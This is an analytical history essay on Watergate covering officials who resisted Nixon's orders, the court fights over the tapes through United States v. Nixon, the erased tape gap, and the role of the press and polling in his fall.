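On the afternoon of 23 June 1972, Haldeman and Ehrlichman summoned Richard Helms, the CIA's director, and his deputy Vernon Walters, an army general (not the tax commissioner), to pass on Nixon's order to use the CIA against the FBI. Helms said that the CIA had nothing to do with the burglary. Haldeman told Vernon Walters to see Gray anyway and suggest that the FBI limit its investigation to the five men already in custody. The White House was most worried about Mexico, because FBI agents were tracing campaign money that had passed through a bank there on its way to the burglars.

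That afternoon the general told Gray that inquiries "south of the border" might expose CIA projects. Gray postponed an interview with Manuel Ogarrio, the Mexican lawyer who had drawn four of the cheques. The House Judiciary Committee found that the general had determined that same day that the FBI's inquiries would not endanger CIA sources in Mexico. Helms told Gray on 27 June that the CIA had no interest in Ogarrio, but still wanted the investigation kept narrow. The next day, according to the CIA's *Watergate Affair* (1972), Helms asked Gray to call off interviews with two CIA employees who had helped supply Hunt with disguises and false identity papers in 1971.

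By then Dean was asking for much more. Walters recorded in *Vernon Walters Memorandum, June 28, 1972* (Walters, 1972) that Dean said some of the accused were "wobbling" and asked whether the CIA could arrange their bail and, if they went to prison, pay their salaries out of covert action funds. Walters refused and said that the agency had to stay out of politics. He added the next day that the CIA would have to clear any such help with its oversight committees in both houses of Congress. But on 28 June he also suggested to Dean that blaming the burglary on Cubans who wanted to know where both parties stood on Castro might be plausible.

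Gray ended the arrangement on 5 July by saying he would have to go ahead with the investigation unless the CIA gave him a document in writing. The general would not write that the inquiry endangered CIA operations, and he said he would ask to see Nixon if anyone directed him to write it. By then the FBI had lost about two weeks in tracing the money.

Much of this account depends on Walters's memoranda, which his CIA colleague Broe condensed in *Chronological Summary of General Walters Memoranda*. Walters began writing them five days after the first meeting, when he already had reason to protect himself. He quoted Haldeman as invoking "the President's wish", then conceded in 1973 that Haldeman had only implied it. The tapes confirm Nixon's order, but they also record Haldeman reporting that Walters "was very happy to be helpful". The House Judiciary Committee named both Helms and Walters among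 those who had impeded the FBI, and the evidence supports that finding for those two weeks.

### Gray, Petersen and the Plumbers

Gray had been acting director only since Hoover's death in May 1972, and he needed Nixon's nomination to keep the job. He passed FBI reports to Dean, who showed them to the campaign's lawyers, and he let Dean sit in on interviews with White House staff. On 28 June Dean and Ehrlichman gave him papers from Hunt's safe that they had withheld from his agents, and told him the papers should never see the light of day. Gray destroyed them. When Petersen asked about them the following April, he at first denied receiving them.

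Yet on 6 July 1972 Gray had warned Nixon by telephone that White House staff were trying to "mortally wound" Nixon by manipulating the FBI and the CIA. Nixon did not ask for names and told Gray to continue his "aggressive and thorough investigation". The account of this call comes mainly from Gray, but he described it to Vernon Walters within a week, long before he had to defend himself in public.

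Henry Petersen's cooperation looked more like ordinary duty. In April 1973 he briefed Nixon repeatedly on the criminal case and gave him a memorandum on the evidence against Haldeman and Ehrlichman. Nixon assured him, "I know the rules of the Grand Jury," and then told the two suspects what he had learned, once within two minutes of Petersen's leaving. Nixon also had Haldeman warn Herbert Kalmbach, who had raised money for the burglars, that another participant "has talked very freely".

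Petersen testified that he had thought it entirely proper to inform the president and that the material was not grand jury information. A member of the House Judiciary Committee repeated this defence in the impeachment debate, in footage held by the WPA Film Library. Petersen had also urged Nixon to remove both aides, and he objected when Nixon opposed immunity for senior officials such as Dean. But a request for a briefing is much harder to refuse than an order to burn files, and Petersen worked for Nixon. A month later, Cox's charter addressed this problem by letting the prosecutor decide what to tell his superiors.

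The White House could also bypass the agencies by using the Plumbers, who could carry out the kind of break-in that Hoover had resisted in 1970 with no agency head in a position to object. The House Judiciary Committee found that campaign contributions paid for part of the unit's work and that the unit used the CIA unlawfully. The CIA gave Hunt a camera as well as his disguise, and last had contact with him three days before the burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Egil Krogh, who had helped run the Plumbers, later lied to the Watergate grand jury about the trip made for that burglary. The Church Committee found no organisational tie between the Plumbers and the interagency committee that grew out of the Huston Plan.

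### Schlesinger and the military

The most dramatic reported refusal, by Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, is also the least certain. Soon after Nixon resigned in August 1974, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had told military commanders in the last days of the presidency not to act on unusual White House orders without checking with him. The story came from the Pentagon, and Schlesinger, its most important witness, had an interest in appearing to have kept the armed forces out of the crisis. No one has found a written order. The chain of command already ran through the secretary of defense, so he may have done little more than remind commanders of the normal rule. There is also no good evidence that Nixon ever gave an order that would have tested the instruction.

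### What made refusal more likely

Officials were most likely to resist when their names would appear on paper. White House aides were similarly wary. When Dean brought Johnnie Walters of the IRS a list of McGovern's supporters, he said the president had not asked him to do so, and he later testified that Ehrlichman had made clear he was not to mention Nixon. Some agencies kept evidence of what they had received. When the White House recalled the Huston Plan, they appear to have removed the staples and photocopied it before sending it back. In February 1973 Dean asked the CIA to retrieve Watergate material it had sent to the Justice Department, leaving only a card behind. Vernon Walters declined, partly because the files would still show that the material had been returned.

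Fear of the law also influenced officials, most clearly at the IRS. A federal statute made it a crime for tax officials to disclose information from a return and required the dismissal of violators. Johnnie Walters later said that his refusal had kept him out of jail. Congress influenced officials even when it knew nothing about the requests, because Hoover, the army and the CIA all expected that they would have to answer to a committee. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had also made specific promises to senators about the prosecutor.

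Having another career to go to probably also made it easier to refuse. Johnnie Walters had an established reputation as a tax lawyer and could offer to resign, while Gray was still hoping to be confirmed in his job. Dean, by his own account, thought the Huston Plan unjustified when Haldeman told him to revive it in 1970, but he wrote a memorandum supporting parts of it to stay on good terms with Haldeman and keep his job. There are too few cases to show how much a secure career mattered compared with the law or an agency's own interests.

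Most of these men kept quiet about what they had refused. Shultz and both men named Walters kept the requests within the government until investigators asked about them in 1973, but Mark Felt, Gray's deputy, leaked to the press.

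## How did the courts get the tapes?

Officials could refuse to help Nixon, but they could not make him give up evidence. The courts ordered him to do so twice. Cox subpoenaed recordings of nine conversations in July 1973 and won in the appeals court that October. Jaworski subpoenaed 64 in April 1974, and the Supreme Court ruled for him 8–0 on 24 July. The recording that did Nixon the most damage, made on 23 June 1972, was not on Cox's list and came out only because of Jaworski's later subpoena.

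### Cox's subpoena and *Nixon v. Sirica*

Nixon answered Cox's subpoena with a letter to Judge Sirica, saying that releasing the recordings would be inconsistent with the public interest and with the constitutional position of the presidency. Cox returned to court the next day. Sirica polled the grand jurors in open court to confirm that they wanted the tapes, then ordered Nixon to explain why he should not produce them. Nixon's lawyers replied that the letter settled the matter, because no court had jurisdiction to go further once a president had claimed executive privilege.

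Cox then had to show why the grand jury needed each recording. His memorandum, which the judges attached to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Nixon v. Sirica* (1973), drew heavily on testimony from the Ervin hearings. Dean had sworn that on 15 September 1972, the day the grand jury indicted the burglars, Nixon congratulated him for keeping the case contained. Haldeman, who had listened to the recording, denied it. Haldeman also testified that Nixon had said $1 million could easily be raised for the defendants but that it would not be right to pay it. Dean did not remember Nixon objecting. One of them might have committed perjury, and the exact words on the tape were the best evidence of that.

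On 29 August Sirica ordered Nixon to deliver the tapes to him so that he could listen in private and decide what the privilege protected. Nixon asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to cancel the order, and Cox asked it to send the tapes straight to the grand jury. The seven judges first tried to avoid a ruling by proposing that Nixon or his delegate go through the tapes with Cox and Charles Alan Wright, Nixon's lawyer, and agree on what the grand jury needed. The lawyers met on three days in September and reported that they could not agree.

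The judges voted five to two on 12 October to uphold Sirica's order with some changes. The majority rejected Nixon's claim that a sitting president was immune from court orders, citing two earlier cases. In the treason trial of Aaron Burr in 1807, Chief Justice John Marshall held that a court could subpoena President Jefferson. In the steel seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills by upholding an order against his commerce secretary. Nixon's lawyers objected that the 1952 order had not named the president. But Sirica's order had to name Nixon because he had taken personal custody of the tapes, and the judges would not let a president avoid review that way.

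Nixon also conceded that executive privilege could not shield officials from prosecution, but he claimed that he alone could decide when the privilege applied. The majority disagreed and held that a president's conversations are "presumptively privileged" but that a strong enough showing of need can overcome the presumption. Nixon had weakened his own position in May 1973 by announcing that he would not invoke privilege against testimony about Watergate. His aides had since described the conversations on television, so there was little confidentiality left to protect. The majority did not rely on any evidence that Nixon himself had broken the law.

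Judge George MacKinnon, dissenting, would have made executive privilege absolute. He cited a memorandum prepared for Truman that listed refusals by seventeen presidents and their department heads. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, quoted in Time, wrote that an absolute privilege "sounds somewhat terrifying" until one realises that the country had lived with it for 184 years. But the memorandum listed refusals to Congress, so MacKinnon had to assume that courts and Congress are in the same position when they demand evidence. That is doubtful in a criminal case, because a court cannot try people fairly without the facts.

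### The 18½-minute gap

Nixon did not appeal, and after the Saturday Night Massacre he agreed to obey the order. His lawyers then disclosed that the system had not recorded two of the nine conversations and that 18½ minutes of a third were gone, as Jaworski and Lacovara (1974) later reminded the Supreme Court in *Brief for the United States*. The unrecorded conversations were a telephone call with John Mitchell three days after the break-in and a meeting with Dean in April 1973.

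The erased passage came from Nixon's talk with Haldeman on 20 June 1972, the same day as the call to Mitchell. Cox had put that morning's meeting first on his list of tapes to obtain. Haldeman and Ehrlichman had each discussed the burglary with other officials before seeing Nixon, and Cox thought the inference that they reported on it to him "almost irresistible".

Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, testified that she might have accidentally erased about five minutes of the tape while transcribing it. In January 1974, a panel of technical experts appointed by Sirica with both sides' agreement concluded that someone had made at least five separate erasures by operating the recorder's controls by hand. That finding makes a single accident very unlikely, but it does not identify who erased the tape, and prosecutors never charged anyone with doing so. A judge can order a person to hand over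 a recording but depends on that person to keep it intact until then.

### Why Nixon didn't destroy the tapes

Nixon's best chance to destroy the tapes was the week between Butterfield's public testimony on 16 July 1973 and Cox's subpoena on 23 July. After the subpoena, destroying them would have been an obvious crime. Nixon spent the first part of that week in hospital with pneumonia. Some of his advisers wanted the tapes destroyed, but Leonard Garment, a White House lawyer, warned that this would be destruction of evidence, since investigators were already asking for them.

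Nixon gave the fullest explanation of why he kept the tapes in his memoirs, though he had every reason to favour an innocent account. He wrote that he had come to see the tapes as insurance in case other aides turned on him as Dean had. His conduct in 1973 is consistent with that. He let Haldeman listen to recordings to prepare his Senate testimony. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he also declared that he had listened to the tapes himself and that they were "entirely consistent with what I know to be the truth". Once he had vouched for them, destroying them would have looked like a confession. He probably also expected executive privilege to keep them private.

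The tapes, the best evidence against Nixon, therefore survived largely because he misjudged how dangerous they were and how well the law would shield them from disclosure. Officials had little chance to preserve them because he had taken sole control of them.

### Jaworski's subpoena

On 1 March 1974 a grand jury indicted Mitchell, Haldeman, Ehrlichman and four others for the cover-up. It also voted 19 to 0 that there was probable cause to believe Nixon had joined the conspiracy, and it authorised Jaworski to name him as an unindicted co-conspirator, someone it considered a participant but did not charge. The court kept this finding under seal until June.

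Jaworski needed evidence for a trial due to begin on 9 September. At his request, Sirica issued a subpoena on 18 April for recordings and papers from 64 conversations. Nixon responded on 30 April by publishing 1,216 pages of edited transcripts. They covered 43 conversations, including parts of 20 that Jaworski had asked for. The next day Nixon's lawyers asked Sirica to cancel the subpoena.

Sirica refused on 20 May. When Nixon appealed, Jaworski asked the Supreme Court to take the case without waiting for the appeals court. The justices agreed within a week and heard argument on 8 July. Nixon's lawyer, James St. Clair, told them that the president was not above the law, but that the law could be applied to him only by impeachment. Jaworski asked who could tell a president that he had misread the Constitution if the Supreme Court could not. Time's *The United States v. Richard M. Nixon, President,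 et al* reports both arguments.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Chief Justice Warren Burger, whom Nixon had appointed, wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) for all eight participating justices. William Rehnquist, a former official in Nixon's Justice Department, recused himself.

Burger first addressed whether Nixon could appeal at all. Someone who objects to a subpoena must normally disobey it, be held in contempt, and then appeal the contempt ruling. This rule keeps side disputes from delaying criminal trials. The justices made an exception for Nixon because they thought it would be "unseemly" to make a president disobey a court in order to get a hearing. They also wanted to avoid long litigation over whether a judge could hold a president in contempt.

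St. Clair next argued that the courts had no real case to decide. Federal courts rule only on disputes between genuinely opposed parties, and Jaworski worked in the executive branch, which Nixon headed. St. Clair compared the disagreement between Nixon and Jaworski to one between two committees of Congress. He added that a president has the final say over federal prosecutions and can therefore decide what evidence prosecutors use.

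The justices traced Jaworski's authority back to Congress, which had given the attorney general power to conduct the government's criminal cases. The attorney general had delegated that power in the Watergate cases to Jaworski through the charter, which expressly allowed him to contest executive privilege. The charter bound the executive branch while it remained in force, as Judge Gesell had held after Cox's firing. The justices held that a court could decide the dispute because Jaworski was acting within his authority when he demanded the evidence, Nixon was resisting him, and the dispute had come up in an ordinary criminal prosecution.

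The justices then applied Rule 17(c), the federal rule on subpoenas for documents in criminal cases. It does not allow a "fishing expedition", so Jaworski had to show that his request was specific and that the tapes were relevant and admissible. He could identify each conversation by time, place and participants because the White House had already given him its daily logs and appointment records. For many of the tapes, he had sworn accounts of what people had said. For the others, the justices accepted that it was reasonable to infer from the timing and the people involved that they had discussed the alleged crimes.

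Admissibility was more difficult. The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside court by people the other side cannot question. But prosecutors can use a defendant's own words against him, and they can often use a conspirator's statements against the other conspirators if he made them to advance the conspiracy. Most of the tapes appeared to include at least one of the defendants. The justices normally defer to a trial judge on these points, but they examined Sirica's decision with special care because the subpoena was addressed to a president.

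They then turned to executive privilege. They held that judges, not the president, decide how far it extends, citing *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Court claimed the power "to say what the law is". But they also accepted that the privilege exists, although the Constitution does not mention it, because presidents need frank advice and advisers may hold back if they expect their words to become public.

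The justices then weighed the two interests. Nixon asserted a general interest in keeping presidential conversations confidential and did not claim that these particular conversations included military or diplomatic secrets. The court trying his aides needed specific facts, and without them the prosecution might collapse. Nixon's claim therefore had to yield to the "demonstrated, specific need for evidence in a pending criminal trial". The justices did not think advisers would become less candid because a criminal case might occasionally expose what they said.

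They offered no evidence for that prediction. They also relied on the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to obtain evidence, although the prosecutor, not a defendant, had asked for it. They argued more persuasively that a court cannot do justice with only some of the facts, whichever side needs the rest.

Jaworski had offered broader grounds for ruling against Nixon. He argued that privilege could not cover conversations that furthered a crime, and that Nixon had given it up by publishing so many transcripts. Justice Lewis Powell had seemed interested in the first argument and, according to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. Nixon*, asked St. Clair what public interest there was in keeping a criminal conspiracy secret. The justices adopted neither ground and declined to review the grand jury's finding about Nixon. Their ruling did not depend on his guilt, so it would also apply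 to an innocent president.

In a footnote, the justices left open how executive privilege should apply to civil lawsuits, demands from Congress, and claims of state secrets. They noted that courts had traditionally shown the "utmost deference" to presidents on military and diplomatic matters. In an earlier case, the Court had said that a judge should sometimes not inspect military secrets, even alone in chambers.

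Nixon might have had a stronger case if he had claimed that the tapes contained national security secrets. He had raised a false national security concern in June 1972, when he had the CIA warn the FBI off its Watergate investigation. But the claim would not have been conclusive. In the first tapes case, the D.C. Circuit had let Nixon withhold national security material at first, while leaving Sirica to decide whether he needed to inspect it.

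### What if Nixon had revoked the charter?

Jaworski's right to bring the case depended on the charter. Burger wrote that it had the force of law "so long as this regulation is extant", but conceded that the attorney general could in theory amend or revoke it. If Attorney General William Saxbe had done so that spring, Jaworski would have lost his guaranteed right to contest privilege, and a more compliant successor could have withdrawn the subpoena, since it was a trial subpoena issued at the prosecution's request. Cox's subpoena had outlasted his firing because it came from a grand jury.

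Jaworski and Lacovara argued that whatever power Nixon had to end the prosecutor's independence could not stop the Court from hearing the case. That argument answered the jurisdictional question well, but it would not have protected Jaworski if Nixon had used the power. The regulation required Nixon to consult eight congressional leaders first, but an attorney general willing to break his word to the Senate might have tried to revoke that requirement along with the rest of the regulation. Judge Gesell's ruling in Cox's case suggested that a court would have called such a step arbitrary. The political damage would also have been serious, since bills for a court-appointed prosecutor were still on the House and Senate calendars.

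Revocation might not have kept the tapes out of the trial. All seven defendants opposed Nixon's attempt to cancel the subpoena, and three of them, Charles Colson, Robert Mardian and Gordon Strachan, had formally joined Jaworski's request for it. They had their own constitutional right to seek evidence and could have pursued the tapes without Jaworski.

Nixon would then have had reason to get the prosecution dropped. When judges reject the government's claim of privilege in a criminal case, they sometimes let it choose between producing the evidence and dismissing the charges. Jaworski and Lacovara argued that Nixon could not have that choice because it would let him end the Watergate prosecution indirectly. A prosecutor who took orders from Nixon would have been very unlikely to make that argument.

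### Why the Senate committee lost its suit

The Ervin committee had also subpoenaed Nixon in July 1973 for recordings of five conversations with Dean and all records relating to the alleged crimes of 25 named people. When Nixon refused, the committee could have sought his prosecution for contempt of Congress or used the Senate's old power to send its Sergeant at Arms to compel compliance. It rejected both as "unseemly and inappropriate", according to *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 4*, a compilation of congressional precedents, and went to court.

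Sirica dismissed the suit on 17 October because no statute gave his court power to hear it. Congress then passed one, Nixon did not veto it, and it took effect in December. The district court then threw out the demand for records on the 25 people as too vague. In February 1974 Judge Gesell dismissed the rest of the suit, partly because publicity about the tapes might prejudice the coming trials.

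The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal on 23 May for a different reason. Bazelon (1974) wrote for the court in *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities v. Nixon* that the committee had to show the tapes were "demonstrably critical" to its work. The House Judiciary Committee already had copies of all five recordings and was using them in its impeachment inquiry, so a second investigation of Nixon's conduct would add little. The senators could also write laws without knowing exactly what Nixon had said. Legislators judge the likely effects of a bill and often act on conflicting testimony, whereas a grand jury investigating perjury may need the precise words. Nixon had by then published edited transcripts of the five conversations, and the committee could not name any law it needed the tapes to write.

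Bazelon's argument was reasonable in May 1974, but the committee's position had been much stronger ten months earlier. When the committee issued the subpoena, nobody else in Congress had the tapes and Nixon had published no transcripts. It lost partly because other investigators obtained the evidence while its suit was in the courts. The judges did not decide how far Congress may investigate a president when it is neither writing laws nor considering impeachment. Cox and Jaworski had won by tying their demands to criminal cases, so their victories were little help to a congressional committee.

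### Why Nixon complied

Judges have no force of their own to use against a president. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged this in 1973 and said that American courts assume officials will obey them. Nixon and his aides tried to keep it uncertain whether he would obey the courts. A White House press officer said in 1973 that Nixon would obey a "definitive" Supreme Court decision, according to vLex's *Nixon, United States v. 418 U.S. 683 (1974)*, a legal reference entry. Nixon never explained what "definitive" meant, and Time reported that in 1974 his aides would not repeat the promise. After the oral argument, St. Clair told reporters that he did not know whether Nixon would comply.

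Jaworski's colleague Philip Lacovara had this in mind when he asked the justices to uphold Sirica's order "definitively". The justices ruled unanimously, which made it very hard for Nixon to claim that the decision was not definitive. He had no dissent to quote, and he had appointed three of the eight justices who ruled.

The threat of impeachment probably mattered more. Tom Railsback, an Illinois Republican on the House Judiciary Committee, had predicted that if Nixon defied the Court he would be "impeached and impeached fast". Vice President Ford, who thought the danger to Nixon was fading, conceded that defiance would create a new situation. By 24 July the committee was three days from its first vote. Open defiance would have given the committee a charge that they could prove without hearing any tapes.

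Custom was also against Nixon. Time noted that no president had ever explicitly defied a direct order of the full Supreme Court. Truman had given up the steel mills when the Court ruled against him. The custom had survived partly by luck. Franklin Roosevelt was apparently ready to defy the Court in 1935 over whether bondholders could demand payment in gold, but the justices ruled in his favour. Still, the Yale law professor Alexander Bickel, who had supported some of Nixon's legal claims, said he knew nobody who thought there was a right to defy a final decree.

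Nixon held out for only a few hours, which The Irish News' *Pressure grows on Richard Nixon to resign* (1974) described as tense. St. Clair read Nixon's answer on live television from California that afternoon. In his *Statement Announcing Intention To Comply With Supreme Court Decision*, Nixon accepted the decision and promised to comply "in all respects". He also claimed a partial victory because the justices had confirmed that executive privilege exists. Later presidents benefited from that part of the ruling.

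Nixon still had some room to delay. St. Clair had suggested that delivering all the tapes might take two months, while Jaworski was thinking of a few days. Nixon announced on 5 August, in *Statement Announcing Availability of Additional Transcripts of Presidential Tape Recordings*, that he had turned over the tapes of 23 June 1972. By then, the House Judiciary Committee had voted without those tapes to recommend his impeachment.

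### What the courts depended on

The courts could order Nixon to produce evidence only if someone could identify it. Butterfield revealed that the tapes existed, and Dean described some of the conversations. Jaworski then used White House logs to list the meetings whose tapes he wanted. Without the logs and the testimony, many of the prosecutors' requests might not have been specific enough for the courts to enforce.

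The prosecutors also needed time. Cox's subpoena took about four months to produce any tapes, and the final ruling on Jaworski's took just over three months, even though the Supreme Court let him skip the appeals court. More than a year passed between Cox's first subpoena and the surrender of the 23 June tapes. Nixon had about two and a half years left in his term in July 1974, so he could not simply wait for it to end. In a president's last year, the same delays might have kept the recordings from investigators until he left office.

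Besides evidence and time, the courts needed a prosecutor who would keep asking for the tapes and a president who would obey their orders. Nixon had Cox fired for refusing to stop, and Jaworski could continue because Nixon left the charter in place. Nixon's fear of Congress helps explain his restraint towards Jaworski and his obedience to the Supreme Court. Without the threat of impeachment, he would have had much less reason to comply, although St. Clair had been wrong to say that impeachment was the only way to enforce the law against a president.

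## What did the press and public opinion contribute?

Nixon obeyed the Supreme Court partly because he feared impeachment. Members of Congress were unlikely to impeach him against the wishes of their voters, who knew about Watergate mainly from newspapers and television. The work of Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, two young reporters at The Washington Post, mattered in 1972 because few other reporters were pursuing the story. But it hardly affected that year's election. The evidence that ended Nixon's presidency came from investigators and courts, although the two reporters get most of the credit in popular accounts.

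### What reporters published in 1972

Woodward had been at the Post for nine months when the burglars were caught. He and Bernstein were two of the ten reporters who worked on its first story about the break-in, according to the journalism institute Poynter. The paper then let the pair work on Watergate full time. One of the Post's reporters said this made the difference, speaking on Behind the Lines' *The press and Watergate*, a public television programme. Woodward and Bernstein had few significant stories that July and spent the month making contacts.

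On 1 August 1972 The Washington Post reported that a $25,000 cheque meant for Nixon's campaign had ended up in a burglar's bank account. In late September it reported that John Mitchell, while still attorney general, had controlled a secret fund for gathering information on the Democrats. On 10 October it described the burglary as part of a much larger campaign of spying and sabotage. The report went well beyond the government's public case, since the grand jury had charged only seven men a few weeks earlier.

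The Washington Post published some 200 articles on Watergate in the first six months, more than twice as many as The New York Times, according to a count in *Watergate Revisited* (Feldstein, 2004). For months, fewer than 15 of the more than 430 reporters in Washington worked only on Watergate. Katharine Graham, the Post's publisher, asked her editor, Ben Bradlee, where everybody else was if the story was so good.

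The Post had little competition on Watergate. The Los Angeles Times had scoops of similar quality, but few people in Washington read it. The New York Times never published an early tip that its reporter Robert Smith received. According to OUPblog, it caught up in January 1973, when Seymour Hersh documented hush money paid to the burglars.

The Post's most famous source was Mark Felt, Gray's deputy at the FBI, whom the reporters called Deep Throat. Woodward met him at night in parking garages. *Watergate's Last Chapter* (Bernstein, 2005) reprints a passage in which Felt confirmed what other sources had hinted, that the FBI and the grand jury had looked only at the break-in and ignored other spying and sabotage. His confirmation was valuable because he was helping to run the investigation and knew its scope. He may have had a personal motive, since Nixon had passed over the bureau's senior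 officials to make Gray, an outsider, acting director.

None of this hurt Nixon at the polls. His approval was 56% in late June 1972 and 62% just after the November election, according to Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings*. Voters had heard of the affair. During the campaign, television covered it about as much as the Vietnam War, according to research by the sociologists Gladys and Kurt Lang summarised in The New Republic's *How Richard Nixon Lost the Battle for Public Opinion*. But most people saw it as something politicians had done to other politicians and did not connect it with Nixon's fitness for office.

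### Who uncovered the crimes?

Edward Jay Epstein challenged the reporters' importance in the magazine Commentary in July 1974, a month before Nixon resigned. His essay, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Did the Press Uncover Watergate?*, called it a "sustaining myth" of journalism that enterprising reporters reveal every great scandal. Epstein pointed out that the FBI had connected the burglars to the White House and traced their money to Nixon's campaign within a week, without help from the press. He thought Woodward and Bernstein had only published parts of the prosecutors' case a few days before it would have come out anyway.

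Epstein also thought the reporters had misunderstood their own sources. No Left Turns' *Watergate and the press* (2005) quotes him as saying that their book barely considered why officials were leaking to them, which he blamed on journalists' reluctance to see the infighting within government. In a passage reproduced in *The Definitive Story about the Press's Role in Watergate* (2005), he reported that prosecutors already suspected Felt. Epstein himself wrongly guessed that Deep Throat was a composite of several people.

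Later records mostly support him on who found the evidence. The historian Stanley Kutler concluded that the Post's reporting had closely followed the FBI's work. The reporters also missed the most important evidence, Nixon's tapes. According to the media historian Campbell, they had a good lead on the taping system, but Bradlee was unenthusiastic and they dropped it. The Senate committee's staff learned about the system from Butterfield.

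But investigators who find evidence don't always act on it. Despite the FBI's discoveries in June 1972, the September indictment went no higher than Hunt and Liddy. David Greenberg, another historian, argues that without the Post's coverage the FBI or the Senate might not have kept digging. Greenberg's argument is the best answer to Epstein, because the cover-up depended on keeping the official case small.

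Woodward went further, telling Feldstein that Ervin had telephoned him with questions and that the senator's inquiry grew out of the Post's stories. He also said Judge Sirica had told him "flat out" that the coverage influenced his decision to get tough with the burglars. Ervin and Sirica were dead by then, and Woodward had an obvious interest in crediting the Post. John Dean is a more useful witness because he had helped run the cover-up and had no reason to flatter the paper. He thought the Post had done "just enough to keep the story alive", which gave legitimacy to investigators inside the government, but had not cracked the case.

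The Post had help with that too. Schudson notes in *A Study in Mythology* (1992) that McGovern kept raising Watergate in his campaign, and that the Democrats' lawsuit against Nixon's campaign forced further disclosures. The General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, and the advocacy group Common Cause also forced disclosures.

Kutler believes that Nixon would have fallen even with a passive press, because the courts and a Democratic Congress were determined to uncover the full scandal. This view is hard to reconcile with the order of events. When the Senate created the Ervin committee in February 1973, McCord had not yet written his letter and no senior official had been charged. Senators knew of a wider operation largely because reporters and the Democrats' lawsuit had made it public.

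### How the legend grew

The legend of Woodward and Bernstein was already forming in the summer of 1973, before the outcome of the scandal was known, when the Columbia Journalism Review titled its article on the Post "How two Davids slew Goliath" (reprinted in McCartney (1973), *Ben Bradlee and Watergate*). The reporters' book, *All the President's Men*, became a bestseller in 1974, and the film followed in 1976. Both told the story from the reporters' point of view, so the FBI, the grand jury and Congress had only minor parts. Woodward has repeatedly rejected the idea that the press brought Nixon down. So did Graham, who said that constitutional processes had caused the resignation, according to The Conversation's *Woodward and Bernstein didn't bring down a president in Watergate*.

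Schudson argues that the legend of the press's role in Watergate has lasted because it serves both journalists, who can present themselves as a brave and independent force, and officials, who can claim that the press is persecuting them. The Nixon White House had promoted the phrase "the media" because it sounded manipulative, and described the press as a separate and irresponsible power. Nixon's supporters and the reporters' admirers therefore both exaggerated how powerful and independent the press was.

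### Pressure on the press

Nixon had ways to punish critical coverage. His administration wiretapped some reporters, audited others' taxes, and put more than 50 journalists on an enemies list. The Justice Department brought antitrust cases against all three commercial television networks. White House aides tried to get CBS to fire Dan Rather, one of its Watergate reporters.

The Post was vulnerable through its television stations, which needed federal licences. In September 1972 Nixon said privately that the company would have "damnable, damnable problems" getting them renewed. Around New Year 1973, four groups, some with ties to Nixon, challenged the licences of its two Florida stations, in Jacksonville and Miami. Nobody has proved that the White House organised this. The company kept both licences, but it had to defend them for years while its newspaper was reporting on the president.

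Public television was more exposed because it depended on federal money. In June 1972 Nixon vetoed a funding bill that had passed the Senate by 82 votes to 1, according to American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Gavel-to-Gavel*. The following January, a board with a majority of Nixon appointees cut most of the system's political programmes. The cuts backfired. Jim Karayn, who ran public television's Washington news unit, wanted to broadcast the Ervin hearings in full to prove that "we are not the government network". The plan passed with the votes of only 52% of the local stations.

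### The audience for the hearings

The three commercial networks carried the hearings for the first five days and then took turns, so that one was always showing the testimony live. All three chose to broadcast Dean's nearly 30 hours of testimony. Public television repeated each day's session in the evening. A survey in Lexington, Kentucky, reported in *Commercial versus public television audiences*, found that the public television audience was about six times its usual size.

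By one estimate, 85% of American households watched at least part of the hearings, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Watergate*. Kohut (2014), in *How the Watergate crisis eroded public support for Richard Nixon*, reports that 71% of Americans told Gallup they had watched live, and 21% said they had watched for ten hours or more. Kohut also reports that the share of the public who considered Watergate a serious matter rather than just politics rose from 31% before the hearings to 53% by August. Only 15% still believed that Nixon had known nothing in advance and had spoken up as soon as he found out, yet 61% opposed forcing him from office.

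### Approval and support for removal

Nixon's approval rating and public demand for his removal changed at different times. The approval figures below come directly from Gallup, and the removal figures come from Gallup polls collected in *Public Opinion on Impeachment* (Murray, 2017).

| Date of poll | Approved of Nixon | Wanted him removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 1973 | 67% | not asked |
| Late April 1973 | 48% | not asked |
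| Late June 1973 | 44% | 19% |
| Early August 1973 | 31% | 26% |
| 5–8 October 1973 | 30% | no figure |
| 19–22 October 1973 | 27% | 33% |
| Early November 1973 | 27% | 38% |
| Early February 1974 | 28% | 37–38% |
| Mid-April 1974 | 25% | 46% (new wording) |
| Early August 1974 | 24% | 57% (new wording) |

Most of Nixon's fall in the polls came before the Saturday Night Massacre, although short accounts often link the two. His approval fell 37 points between January and early October 1973, and only six more before he resigned. Measuring from January somewhat exaggerates the fall, because the Vietnam cease-fire had just raised his approval from 51%. Kohut notes that voters were also increasingly worried about inflation, so Watergate was not the only cause. The drop from 30% to 27% in October could be sampling error, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned between the two polls over an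 unrelated scandal.

The firing had a clearer effect on support for removal. Gallup happened to be interviewing people that weekend. Three in ten of those it reached on Friday and Saturday wanted Nixon removed, compared with 45% of those reached on Sunday and Monday, according to Gallup's *More Said 'Fire Nixon' After Nixon Fired Cox*. The two groups may have differed in other ways. Support fell to 28% later that month, after Nixon promised to surrender the tapes, then rose to 38% in early November, just after his lawyers admitted that two of the recordings did not exist. The firing seems to have persuaded some people who already disapproved of Nixon that he should be removed.

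The rise from 38% to 46% in the spring is harder to interpret because Gallup changed its question. It had been asking whether Nixon should be "impeached and compelled to leave". The new question asked whether his actions were serious enough to warrant removal, and more people may have agreed simply because the wording sounded milder.

### Did opinion drive Congress or follow it?

In *The Battle for Public Opinion* (1983), the Langs found that the press drove events only in the early phase, when the Post linked the burglars to Nixon's staff. After that, it mattered mostly because it reported and televised what Congress and the courts were doing. In their view, the hearings did little to change beliefs about Nixon's guilt but made impeachment easier to accept once there was clear proof. Partisans who had followed the scandal closely were the least likely to change their minds.

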